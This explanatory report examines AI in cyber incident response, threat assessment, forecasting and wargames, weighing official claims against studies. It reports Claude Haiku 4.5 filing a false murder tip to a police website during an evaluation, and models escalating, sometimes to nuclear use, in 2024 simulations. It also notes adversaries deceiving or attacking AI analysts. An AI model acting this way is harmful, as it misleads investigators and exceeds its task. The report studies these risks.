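Fujimoto and Benz suggest that confidence-building measures, which reduce suspicion through steps such as exchanging information about military AI projects, may suit AI better than formal limits for now. These measures were the most popular choice among the survey's nuclear respondents, with 72% support, against 62% for prohibitions on specific uses. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of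 Pennsylvania, argues that there is more room for cooperation on AI and nuclear weapons than on many other nuclear questions. Cooperation on those other questions has been limited. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, and that year's review of the Nonproliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document.

The objection is also much weaker against rules that a country adopts for its own protection. The United States stopped using liquid-fuelled missiles and reduced its use of sensitive explosives in warheads because accidents threatened Americans, and it did so without needing to inspect Russian silos first. A country that audits its warning software is less likely to act on a false alarm, whatever its rivals do. Requiring a person to sign every attribution and state a level of confidence also protects the country that adopts the rule, regardless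 of what its rivals do.

Verification matters more for Kimball's proposal to end prompt retaliation. A president who gives up the ability to launch within minutes has to believe that enough weapons, and someone with authority to use them, would survive an attack. Submarines that are hard to find can provide much of that assurance without any inspection. A country with few of them would take a larger risk and would want better evidence of its rival's intentions than a summit statement.

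## How AI is used in cyber incident response, and whether it saves time

People have more experience using AI to defend their own networks than in any other part of this chain, and researchers have measured the results more carefully. Incident response is the work of detecting, analysing, containing and removing a suspected cyber intrusion, then recovering from it. Large organisations run it from a security operations centre, a team that watches their networks and investigates anything suspicious.

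### From an alert to a working network

Suppose the electricity company has such a centre. Its sensors compare network events with a set of rules, and the contractor's 3 a.m. login matches one. The alert joins a long queue. Centres receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, according to *Advancing Autonomous Incident Response* (2025), and most are harmless.

A junior analyst picks it up. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe this stage in detail, because two members of their team worked as analysts in a university's security operations centre. For a typical alert, the analyst makes four searches:

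1. She checks the outside address against databases of known malicious servers.
2. She searches the logs for the internal machine that communicated with it.
3. She looks up which device was using that internal address at the time.
4. She finds out who owns the device.

Each search depends on earlier results and uses a different system, so the analyst spends much of her shift copying values from one browser tab to another. Deciding whether the alert is a real intrusion takes only a small part of the time.

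If an alert looks real, more experienced responders take over and work out how the intruder got in and which other machines he reached. After containing the intrusion, they delete anything he left behind, close the gap he used, restore damaged systems from clean backups and reconnect them. Someone also has to write a report.

### What software now does

Software can help with nearly every part of cyber incident response. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, 2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations and identified 15 uses for language models. The practitioners rated summarising threat news and writing incident reports among the most useful and practical. Most rejected language models for core decisions, such as whether an attack is happening, though some of the interviews date from early 2025, when models were much weaker.

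Software can group related alerts before an analyst sees them, so that a login and the copying of files, for example, reach her as one case instead of two. Language models then help her read unfamiliar material. One interviewee who could not make sense of a log from a wireless network controller gave a model the device's documentation, followed by the log. Models can also turn a question in plain English into a database query or explain a piece of code.

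AI agents can do several of these jobs in a row. The agent that Banstola and colleagues built reads an alert, runs the searches and drafts the report an analyst would otherwise write. It can look things up but cannot disable an account or change any system, so its mistakes do no harm unless a person acts on them.

Practitioners disagree about letting software contain incidents. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that automated actions were too risky. Another thought delay was the bigger risk, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated part of the response to "impossible traveller" alerts, which appear when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

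The US Army also wants automatic containment. Through Project Griffin, it aims to build agents that read data from its network sensors and "automatically execute defensive actions", according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026). An Army official warned in the same report that adversaries could attack the agents themselves, which would leave the network more exposed than before.

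For now, people check the work of Army Cyber Command's existing AI agents. The command trains the agents in a sealed test environment before letting them into the Army's network and plans to loosen their restrictions over time, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). "All work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop," the command's head, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026. A governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised, as Ceder (2026) reported in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*.

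### What officials say they have saved

American officials have described large savings, usually at conferences or in press releases. CyberScoop reported two of the claims below, in *Cyber Command touts AI-driven gains in cybersecurity, network monitoring* and *CISA boasts AI automation improvements to threat analysis, mission support* (2026). The Army's claims come from Ceder's report and from *Forging the Future* (2025) by Roman, Army Cyber Command's head of public affairs. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, announced its result in *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). The last claim comes from Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) and concerns the Maven Smart System, which is targeting software, not a cyber tool.

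| Source of claim | Work | Before | With AI | Who measured it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Command, 2025 | Analysing network traffic and code | "hours, days, weeks" | "minutes and hours" | A senior official's description; no method given |
| Army Cyber Command, 2025 | Finding hidden enemy servers in internet traffic | Days | Minutes | The command's own account; no method given |
| Army Cyber Command, 2026 | Unnamed work of an analytics support officer | Six months | Two days | Its commander's statement; no method given |
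| CISA, May 2026 | Triage of threats | No figure | "very fast" | Officials' statements; no measurement given |
| PNNL, January 2026 | Defending a simulated water plant | Weeks | Three hours | The laboratory's own test, set against the typical time |
| Maven study, 2024 | Running a targeting operation | Over 2,000 people | 20 people | A researcher's comparison with the Iraq war |

Cyber Command's claim is too vague to test. Morgan Adamski, its executive director, did not name a task or explain who had timed it. Her description would fit a job cut from two hours to one or from three weeks to five minutes. The Army's claim that work took two days instead of six months is more specific and implies a speedup of about 90 times. But Eubank did not identify the work, and the officer may have been doing other things during those six months.

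CISA's officials made a more modest claim. Tammy Barbour, who manages the agency's applications, said AI let analysts triage quickly and "focus on what matters versus the noise". She also said "we're still kind of in our infancy" and that the agency struggled with old workflows, outdated systems and colleagues who were attached to their spreadsheets. Her colleague Lauren Wind said automation is much harder for an organisation that has not worked out how to structure its data. These admissions make the claim easier to believe, but neither official gave a figure for the time saved.

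Cyber Command's Panoptic Junction pilot is often mentioned alongside these claims, although its published result is about detection. The tool combines the Pentagon's records on each computer system with threat intelligence to work out where that system is most vulnerable. A second set of AI functions then searches the system's event logs for suspicious activity. Roman reports that the prototype detected malicious activity with an 87% success rate and then moved to a 12-month pilot.

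Lt. Gen. Maria Barrett, then head of Army Cyber Command, said any missed detections were either unsuccessful attacks or behaviour that could count as benign, according to DefenseScoop's *Army Cyber AI monitoring tool moves to 12-month pilot*. This is only partly reassuring, because defenders would want to know about a failed intruder who may try again. Reducing false alarms was one of the pilot's aims, but the Army did not give their rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tool saves analysts time or gives them more alerts to investigate.

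After an attack, defenders usually receive a written account of what happened. To be sure their new protections work, they have to rebuild the attack and run it against their own systems, which PNNL says can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. PNNL's agent, ALOHA, uses Anthropic's Claude model to rebuild the attack from a description in plain English, correcting its own errors along the way. It then attacks an isolated version of the target, the defenders improve their protections, and ALOHA attacks again. PNNL reported that in its test on a simulated water treatment plant, defending against an attack of more than 100 steps took three hours.

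The laboratory did not time a human team on the same attack, and its figure of "weeks" is the typical time for rebuilding an attack. The gap is still so large that a rough baseline probably cannot explain all of it. ALOHA mainly helps defenders prepare for the next attack, and the test did not show that anyone could remove an intruder from a live water plant in three hours.

The Maven comparison uses a strong baseline. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes a passage according to which many people consider the Iraq war's targeting cell the most efficient that American forces have ever had. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched that cell's performance with about a hundredth of the staff, 20 people instead of 2,000. But sensors, networks and ordinary computers also improved greatly in the two decades between the operations, so AI does not explain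 the whole difference. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Maven also cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. This may be the same hundredfold staff saving restated as time.

According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. The figure doesn't show how many of those targets were the right ones.

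### Studies of analysts with and without AI

Researchers who timed analysts found smaller savings than officials describe. The largest saving came from Microsoft's test of its own product, reported by Bono (2025) in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. He randomly divided 167 professional analysts into three groups and gave each analyst 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without help. Another saw the AI agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. The third group received the emails in the same order but did not know that an AI had chosen it.

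Bono estimated that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. They read only slightly faster, averaging 51 seconds per email against 57 for the unaided group, and that difference could easily be due to chance. About 83% of the gain came from not reading emails that the agent had classified as harmless, because the product normally closes those without human review. If 12 of every 100 emails are malicious and the agent sorts them perfectly, an analyst reads 12 emails instead of 100.

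Bono calculated the figure of 6.5 by assuming that analysts read only the flagged emails, but the aided analysts in the trial went through all 25. The figure also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, and it made none on the original sample of 93 emails. When Bono assumed 80% accuracy and a larger share of malicious emails, the gain fell to 3.1 times. The share of malicious emails caught rose from 79% to 88% with the perfect agent, but did not change significantly with the less accurate one.

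A second vendor study looked at longer investigations. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ran it with Dropzone AI, a company that sells AI for security operations centres. The 148 analysts investigated two scenarios, and those with AI finished the first 45% faster and the second 61% faster. Their accuracy was 97% in the first scenario, against 86% for analysts without AI, and 85% against 81% in the second, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025). The press release, *New CSA Study Finds AI Improves Analyst Accuracy* (2025), advertised a larger improvement of 22–29%, but that figure covers only accuracy "in identifying required actions", according to Dropzone AI's *Beyond the Hype*. On its page, the company promises "no vendor spin" and calls the data independent, which is hard to accept from a partner in the study.

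Studies without vendor involvement are smaller. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025), a project of Australia's national science agency, tested an assistant that suggests which information to look at without recommending an answer. Thirteen people who were not security analysts classified alerts 21% more accurately and took 24% less time when the assistant gave all its suggestions at once. The results were mixed when they exchanged suggestions with the assistant over several rounds.

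Banstola and colleagues examined 108 real alerts that analysts at the university had handled with the agent in the summer of 2026, and estimated that its three main users saved 30–50% of their time. One of them took a median of 7.6 minutes per alert, compared with an estimated 15 by hand. The baseline is weak because the analysts estimated it themselves and chose which alerts to give the agent. However, the times recorded with the agent include interruptions, so the true saving could also be larger.

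That study also shows how checking can use up the time a tool saves. In the first month, analysts used the agent on only three alerts. They did not trust its written account of what a database contained, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each original page, which an analyst could check at a glance. Over the last four weeks, analysts used the agent on 48% of alerts.

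Two other studies also suggest that AI saves time. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), another Microsoft study, found that three months after adopting the company's AI assistant, organisations resolved incidents about 30% faster than a comparison group, but it could not establish that the assistant was the cause. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* reports that AI cut an investigation in a simulated centre from three hours to one.

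Apart from Bono's trial, researchers found time savings of roughly a quarter to two-thirds, far below the Army's factor of 90. Officials are not necessarily exaggerating, because the studies mostly used weaker models than agencies could buy today, and the university's agent ran on a single small computer. People in the studies also still had to read and check the results, while officials may be describing jobs that software does almost entirely by itself. The trial of the phishing agent suggests that human review matters a great deal, since most of the agent's gain came from removing it.

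### Why faster analysis may not mean a much faster response

An accurate claim about how much faster analysis has become can still mislead readers about the speed of the whole response. Suppose a power company needs ten hours to deal with an intrusion: six for analysis, three for approval and one for action. If software makes the analysis sixty times faster, it takes six minutes. The total falls to 4.1 hours, so the whole response is only about 2.4 times faster.

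Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup when only part of a task gets faster. If a share *p* of the work becomes *k* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*) times faster. Here analysis is 60% of the work (*p* = 0.6) and becomes 60 times faster (*k* = 60), so the whole response becomes about 2.4 times faster. Even instant analysis would make it only 2.5 times faster, because four hours of other work would remain.

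Sceptics argue that agencies have already reached this point. According to an article in The Cipher Brief, an analyst may now receive a machine's findings in seconds and "still wait hours or days" for other agencies to coordinate, someone to validate the sources or a superior to approve the report. The article is about intelligence reports, but network defenders have similar complaints. OMB's *Readout of the White House Convening on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a meeting of federal security chiefs and technology companies, concluded that "foundational gaps limit AI impact". The gaps include incomplete knowledge of which machines an agency owns and who can log in to them.

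The military has the same difficulty. Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who leads the defence of the Pentagon's networks, said in November 2026 that the Pentagon could not reach the speed it needed without standardising how it builds those networks (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization*). An AI agent cannot search logs it cannot access, and it may misread logs if each office keeps them in a different format.

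Some delays also serve a purpose. In GovCIO's *FBI Scales Defensive AI to Strengthen Cybersecurity Operations*, Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's cyber division, said his staff could no longer read logs by hand but had to preserve the chain of custody, the record of who has handled each piece of evidence. An investigator who skips that record to save time may lose the case in court.

Supporters of automation reply that if approval is now the slowest step, agencies should automate that too. In a July 2026 speech published by the Lexington Institute (2026), Katherine Sutton, a senior Pentagon cyber official, said it would no longer be acceptable for an operator to spend hours looking at a screen. The arithmetic partly supports her, but the case for automating approval also depends on what happens during the three hours it takes. If the manager spends ten minutes considering the request and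 the rest of the time asleep or in meetings, the company can remove most of the delay by keeping a manager on duty.

| Change | Analysis | Approval | Action | Total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 hours | 3 hours | 1 hour | 10 hours | – |
| Faster analysis | 6 minutes | 3 hours | 1 hour | 4.1 hours | 2.4 times |
| Faster analysis, manager on duty | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 1.3 hours | 7.9 times |
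| Faster analysis, no approval | 6 minutes | None | 1 hour | 1.1 hours | 9.1 times |

Once a manager is on duty, removing her from the decision saves only another ten minutes. Those ten minutes matter against a fast attacker, but they also give someone time to notice a mistake. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of an AI agent that investigates alerts, found that the agent caught 97% of real threats but accepted 85 of 319 false alarms as real. If the agent could disconnect machines without approval, about one false alarm in four would take a working machine offline.

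The company might accept that rate for office laptops, but not for a server that controls a substation. A person should still approve cutting off that server. A response that reaches a foreign network carries other risks.

### What agencies do not publish

Governments are already spending on the assumption that AI makes defence faster. Cyber Command requested $5 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" effort in fiscal year 2026 and $138 million for 2027, according to Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*. Its budget documents say that operators must respond to threats "faster than human operators alone can achieve". None of the official accounts described here gives the figures needed to judge whether they do:

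- the median time from alert to containment, before and after the agency adopted AI, for similar incidents
- how much of that time goes on analysis, on waiting for approval and on action
- the hours that staff spend checking AI output and investigating its false alarms
- how often software isolates the wrong machine, and how long it takes to restore it
- how often the person approving an action refuses

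Agencies may have collected some of this data and kept it secret. They have a fair reason to hide exact response times, since an intruder who knew them would know how long he had to work. He would learn much less from the percentage change in those times. An agency could assign incoming alerts at random to analysts with and without the software, as Microsoft did with its analysts, and publish only the difference in time and errors.

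## Whether machine threat assessments are accurate enough to act on

Faster analysis helps only if the result is accurate enough to act on. Whether an alarm should be believed depends on the system's accuracy and on the base rate, which is the share of examined cases that are real threats. When real threats are rare, even a system that judges 98% of cases correctly can produce mostly false positives, meaning alarms where there is no threat.

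### Ninety flagged tips, four real threats

The Washington Times reported that the FBI received an average of 4,300 tips a day. The bureau has not published its scoring software's accuracy, so the other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one tip in a thousand concerns a real threat, and the software flags 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the other tips.

On an average day, the software would flag about 4.1 of the 4.3 real threats and about 86 of the 4,296 harmless tips. Examiners would see about 90 flagged tips, of which about four are real.

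Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation. In words, the chance that an alarm is real equals the real alarms divided by all alarms, real and false. In symbols, with *T* for a threat and *A* for an alarm:

P(T | A) = P(A | T) × P(T) / [P(A | T) × P(T) + P(A | not T) × P(not T)]

If 1 in 1,000 cases is a real threat, and a system raises an alarm for 95% of threats and 2% of other cases, then the probability that an alarm indicates a real threat is (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999), which is 4.5%, or about 1 in 22.

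Software this accurate would be very useful for triage. Paul Abbate, then the FBI's deputy director, said the bureau used AI to prioritise complaints "so that nothing is missed". In this example, examiners who started with the 90 flagged tips would reach nearly all the real threats before lunch, instead of having to search through thousands of tips to find them. But if they ignored every unflagged tip, they would miss about 78 real threats a year.

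Whether 4.5% is high enough to act on depends on the action. If *p* is the chance that the threat is real, *b* the benefit of acting on a real threat and *c* the harm of acting on a false one, acting makes sense when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*. At 4.5%, the benefit has to be more than 21 times the harm. Telephoning a school easily meets that condition, but sending armed officers into a house may not, because they would raid about 21 harmless households for every dangerous one.

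An agency can raise the share of its alarms that are real by running a second check before it does anything drastic. If the second check were as accurate as the first, it would leave about 3.9 real threats and 1.7 false ones, so 69% of the remaining alarms would be real. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. A second model trained on the same past tips would probably repeat many of the first one's errors.

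### Alarms for events that happen once in decades

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) considers a small computer network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught every intrusion could raise a false alarm on only about one in 100,000 harmless records. If it raised one on every 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach the lower false-alarm rate while still catching most intrusions, and believed that so many false alarms would soon teach the person on duty to ignore every alarm.

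Warning of war is even harder. Suppose a government uses the same system, with the same accuracy, to judge every morning whether a rival is about to launch a surprise attack, and such an attack happens once in 30 years.

| Use of the same system | Cases examined | Real cases | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI tips, one day | 4,300 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 86 | 4.5% |
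| Axelsson's network, one day | 1,000,000 | 20 | 19 | 20,000 | 0.1% |
| Daily check for an attack, 30 years | 10,957 | 1 | 0.95 | 219 | 0.4% |

The government would get about seven false alarms a year. Mobilising each time would exhaust its army and might well frighten the rival into mobilising too. But if the government got used to false alarms, it would probably ignore a real one.

For at least half the alarms to be real, the system could give no more than about one false alarm in 32 years. To be 95% sure from observation alone that it met this limit, testers would have to run it for about 95 years without a false alarm.

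Supporters can fairly object that no sensible agency would use a warning system this way. Analysts follow many signs over weeks, and a weak alarm may only lead them to order another satellite picture. The same test of benefit against harm justifies doing so, since an extra picture costs very little. But this argument supports using the system only to decide where to look, not to set off a military response.

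### Few wars to learn from

The FBI's software could learn from a very large number of tips that people had reviewed. But surprise attacks by one major power on another are so rare that a model has only a handful of examples to learn from, each with different weapons, leaders and terrain.

With so few past crises to learn from, a program can easily find patterns that mean nothing. Suppose researchers record 1,000 yes-or-no signs for each of ten crises. A sign unrelated to war is like a coin toss, and it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of correctly matching which of the ten crises ended in war. Even if all 1,000 signs are worthless, about one of them, on average, will appear to predict war perfectly.

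Opponents, unlike storms, also change their behaviour when they learn how they are being tracked. If a model has learned that a rival always moves field hospitals to the border before attacking, it will score very well on past wars. But a rival who discovers this can attack without moving the hospitals, or move them as a bluff. Even a successful warning can distort the data, because if a government reinforces its border in time and the rival backs down, the records will show an alarm with no attack.

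Another weakness of testing language models on past events is that their training data may include the outcomes. A model that appears to predict Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine may simply be recalling it. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites research showing that telling a model to pretend not to know an outcome does not reliably make it reason without that knowledge. The most trustworthy tests therefore use questions about events that have not happened yet.

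### Language models against expert forecasters

On such tests, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a regular contest in which AI forecasting programs, or "bots", face ten professional forecasters on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these scores for a team of the ten best bots:

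| Season | Bots' average score per question against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero would mean that the two teams did equally well. For an event that happens, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability divided by the professionals' probability. If the professionals had given such an event a 60% chance, a score of −20 would mean that the bots had given it only 49%, and −0.26 would mean 59.8%. The summer gap was far too small to be statistically significant. Scored individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Adding more bots made the bot team worse, and all 274 together scored −12.08.

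ForecastBench, a rival test, gives a similar result. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the scores of systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench uses the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds designed in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. On this index, a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. By August, Cassi's system had a score of 76.6 on questions taken from prediction markets, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters.

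The superforecasters in that comparison made their predictions in July 2024, and the institute adjusts statistically for the fact that the AI systems answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human score. The firm sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The Metaculus contest avoids this problem because people and bots forecast in the same season.

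A more serious doubt for intelligence agencies is that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price for each market question, which is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than if they had copied that price. After allowing for the number of tests, none clearly did better. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, and the lower score is barely better than always answering 50%.

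An analyst who wants to know whether a rival's submarines will leave port next week usually has no market price to consult. The baseline models also lacked the best systems' search tools, so their score of 51.5 almost certainly understates what an agency could achieve. Still, a good score on public questions is weak evidence of accuracy on secret ones, which have no crowd forecast to build on.

Average scores are also a poor measure of how well a forecaster predicts rare disasters. If a forecaster answered 0% to 1,000 questions about possible surprise attacks and one attack happened, the forecaster would still score about 97 on the Brier Index despite giving no warning of it.

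How quickly a model revises its assessment also matters, since evidence changes by the hour in a crisis. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* describes an earlier test, EvolveCast (2025), in which models given new evidence revised their forecasts too little and inconsistently. Newer models may do better.

Robert de Neufville, a skilled forecaster, argued in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he has since changed his mind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he says that an AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour and can base almost every part of a forecast on historical base rates. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus results support his view. He also thinks a probability alone is of limited use to decision-makers, who need to know why an event is likely and what would change the odds. For example, a president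 told that there is a 30% chance of an attack would want to know whether a telephone call could reduce it to 10%.

### Tests of attribution and analysis

The evidence on cyber attribution is older and weaker. *AURA* (2025) tested four models that their makers have since replaced. GPT-4o's first guess from more than 150 known hacking groups was correct in 63% of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first guess at the country was correct in 83% of cases, and one of its first two guesses was always correct.

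Those percentages match 19 and 25 correct answers out of 30, so the test was probably small. If so, the true success rate for countries could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 93%. Even at 83%, a government that relied on the first guess would accuse the wrong country about one time in six. Two candidates give investigators a good start, but they don't justify a public accusation, because one of them is innocent.

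*CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) is closer to real work because it follows the daily routine of a company's threat analysts, who choose relevant articles, search for more evidence and draft a report. Models substantially reduced the analysts' workload. The models still struggled to find the relevant articles without also selecting many irrelevant ones, and to identify the intruders' techniques, which are often important evidence for attribution.

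*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of the field, reports that none of the models tested met a standard analysts would accept for complex attribution. It calls the models' triage "adequate", a more favorable assessment than *CyberThreat-Eval* itself gives. Both report that the models do worse as a task requires more reasoning from uncertain evidence.

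Broader intelligence analysis is hard to test because there is often no agreed right answer. *Before the Action* (2026) gave 15 models 988 cases and asked them to propose hypotheses, with and without 12 techniques based on those that intelligence analysts use. It compared the answers with one another and with a scoring guide. This is a reasonable test of whether a model considers enough explanations, but it doesn't show whether the model would settle on the right one.

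None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better. The tests are also weak evidence that machines cannot do attribution. But no published result yet justifies letting a model decide an attribution on its own.

### Contaminated inputs

Relying on test scores also means assuming that the material a model reads is mostly genuine. A hostile state has good reason to make that material misleading, and it can do so by hiding real preparations, inventing false ones or making its own operation look like someone else's.

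Cyber attackers can easily make an attack look like another group's work by copying text or tools associated with that group. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) lists detecting such "false flags" as a separate task in attribution. In the power company case, the rented server resembled one that a foreign military service had used. The resemblance might be a genuine clue, or the intruder might have read a public report about the service and rented a similar server on purpose. Software that mainly measures similarity will give both explanations the same score.

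False flags fool human analysts as well as models. But an intruder who can buy the model an agency uses can test a deception on it repeatedly before the real operation, which he cannot do with the agency's staff.

Fabricated media are a problem for agencies that monitor public sources. During the dispute between the United States and Denmark over Greenland, fake videos with the branding of real news organisations described a secret plan to send Ukrainian soldiers to the island. Software that gathers news could count ten copies of such a video as ten separate reports. If one AI system then summarises the story and another finds the summary, the claim seems to have an additional source.

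Machines can also file false reports when nobody has told them to deceive anyone. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model was supposed to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a killing.

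The tip did no known harm to the investigation, because the site recorded it as spam and it never reached the police. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, almost twelve weeks later. Two days after that, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour. The company described the real-world impact of the cases it had found as minimal. The police replied that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families", and asked technology companies to stop their systems from sending false information.

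One blocked tip is weak evidence of how many others get through. The spam filter worked in this case, but the police had not known there was anything to look for, and other companies may not search their records or report what they find.

A large number of machine-made tips would lower the base rate of real threats. Suppose the FBI received another 4,300 false tips a day, and the software in the earlier example flagged 2% of them, as it does with ordinary harmless tips. Examiners would then see about 176 flagged tips a day, still with only four real threats among them, and the share that were real would fall from 4.5% to 2.3%. If the fakes were convincing enough that the software flagged half of them, examiners would face more than 2,200 flagged tips a day. The software would still catch 95% of real threats, but only about 0.2% of the tips it flagged would be real, too few for the flags to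 be of much use.

### How well human analysts do

Supporters of automation reply that the software should be compared with people, who also miss threats and raise false alarms. Bayes' rule applies to them too. A reviewer who caught 80% of real threats and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless tips would pass on about 218 tips a day, of which only three or four would be real threats. An agency that chose that reviewer over the hypothetical software would get more false alarms and miss more threats.

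Human threat assessments have sometimes been badly wrong. In January 2018 a caller warned the FBI's tip line about Nikolas Cruz, but staff did not pass the warning to the bureau's Miami office. Less than six weeks later he killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. Israeli military intelligence thought war unlikely until hours before Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973. American agencies made the opposite error in 2002, when they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

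Analysts sometimes assess threats very well. American and British agencies correctly warned that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022, though many officials wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

Famous cases are a poor measure of accuracy because failures become public more often than successes, and agencies seldom publish a full count of either. Forecasting contests provide better data, but on unusually good forecasters. For 57 market questions from July 2024, Dominus calculated an average squared error of 0.083 for the superforecasters and 0.100 for the market. An average analyst facing a deadline and pressure from a worried superior would probably do worse.

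The reply is therefore strong for sorting tips and for routine forecasts, where a machine may already be the better choice. It is less convincing for warning of war, because poor human performance does not make an untested system accurate. Machines also make mistakes on a larger scale. A tired reviewer may misjudge one kind of tip for a shift, but software with the same flaw will misjudge every such tip until someone notices.

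One clear advantage of machines is that they are easier to test than people. An agency can run 100,000 old tips through its software overnight and compare two versions on the same cases, which it cannot do with its staff.

### What agencies would have to publish

Outsiders could judge whether a system is accurate enough if an agency published these figures for each use:

- **The base rate:** how many cases the system examined in a year, and how many turned out to be real threats
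- **The miss rate:** the share of real threats that it failed to flag
- **The false positive rate:** the share of harmless cases that it flagged
- **The share of alarms that were real:** the figure that matters most to the person who has to respond
- **Calibration:** how often events happened when the system gave them, for example, a 70% chance
- **Accuracy under deception:** the same rates when testers add false flags, fabricated media and machine-made reports
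- **The human comparison:** the same rates for experienced staff who judged the same cases without the system

The miss rate is the hardest to measure, because nobody normally investigates the tips that software ranks low. In the FBI example, about one unflagged tip in 20,000 would concern a real threat. If auditors read 100 randomly chosen unflagged tips every day, they would find a missed threat about twice a year. They would learn faster by hiding realistic test tips in the queue, and by checking after every attack whether someone had warned the bureau about the attacker.

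Agencies could publish yearly error rates without revealing which phrases raise a tip's score or which signs of war a model tracks. For warnings of war, an agency may have had too few real attacks to calculate a meaningful miss rate, but it could still publish the number of false alarms and acknowledge that the miss rate is unknown.

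## How language models behave in simulated crises

A language model that accurately forecasts a rival's next move can still give bad advice about how to respond. Nearly all the public evidence on such advice comes from wargames, exercises in which players act as leaders in an imagined conflict. Concern about machines in wargames is older than language models. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) cites research finding that when the US military tried replacing human players with computer models, play became more "rational" but also involved more use of nuclear weapons.

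### The experiments of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put a single model in charge of all eight countries in an invented world. For 14 simulated days, each country chose up to three actions a day from 27 options, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Countries could also send each other messages. Another model described the consequences of their actions. The researchers did not mention that this was a simulation, and told the models that their actions would have real effects.

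Rivera and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in a simulated game between countries. Most models escalated even when the game began peacefully. The escalation was sudden and hard to predict, countries armed against one another, and in rare cases a model launched nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones. GPT-4-Base escalated most, but it lacked the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, so it is a poor guide to the products that officials use. Rivera and colleagues warned that the details of their prompts probably affected the results.

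Lamparth and colleagues ran their experiment with a large group of human experts, which most such experiments lack. They divided 214 people with national security backgrounds into 48 teams and asked them to advise the US president. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats crowd an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan. Later, a new American AI weapon misfires and kills some of the militia. The researchers then had three OpenAI models simulate teams playing the same game.

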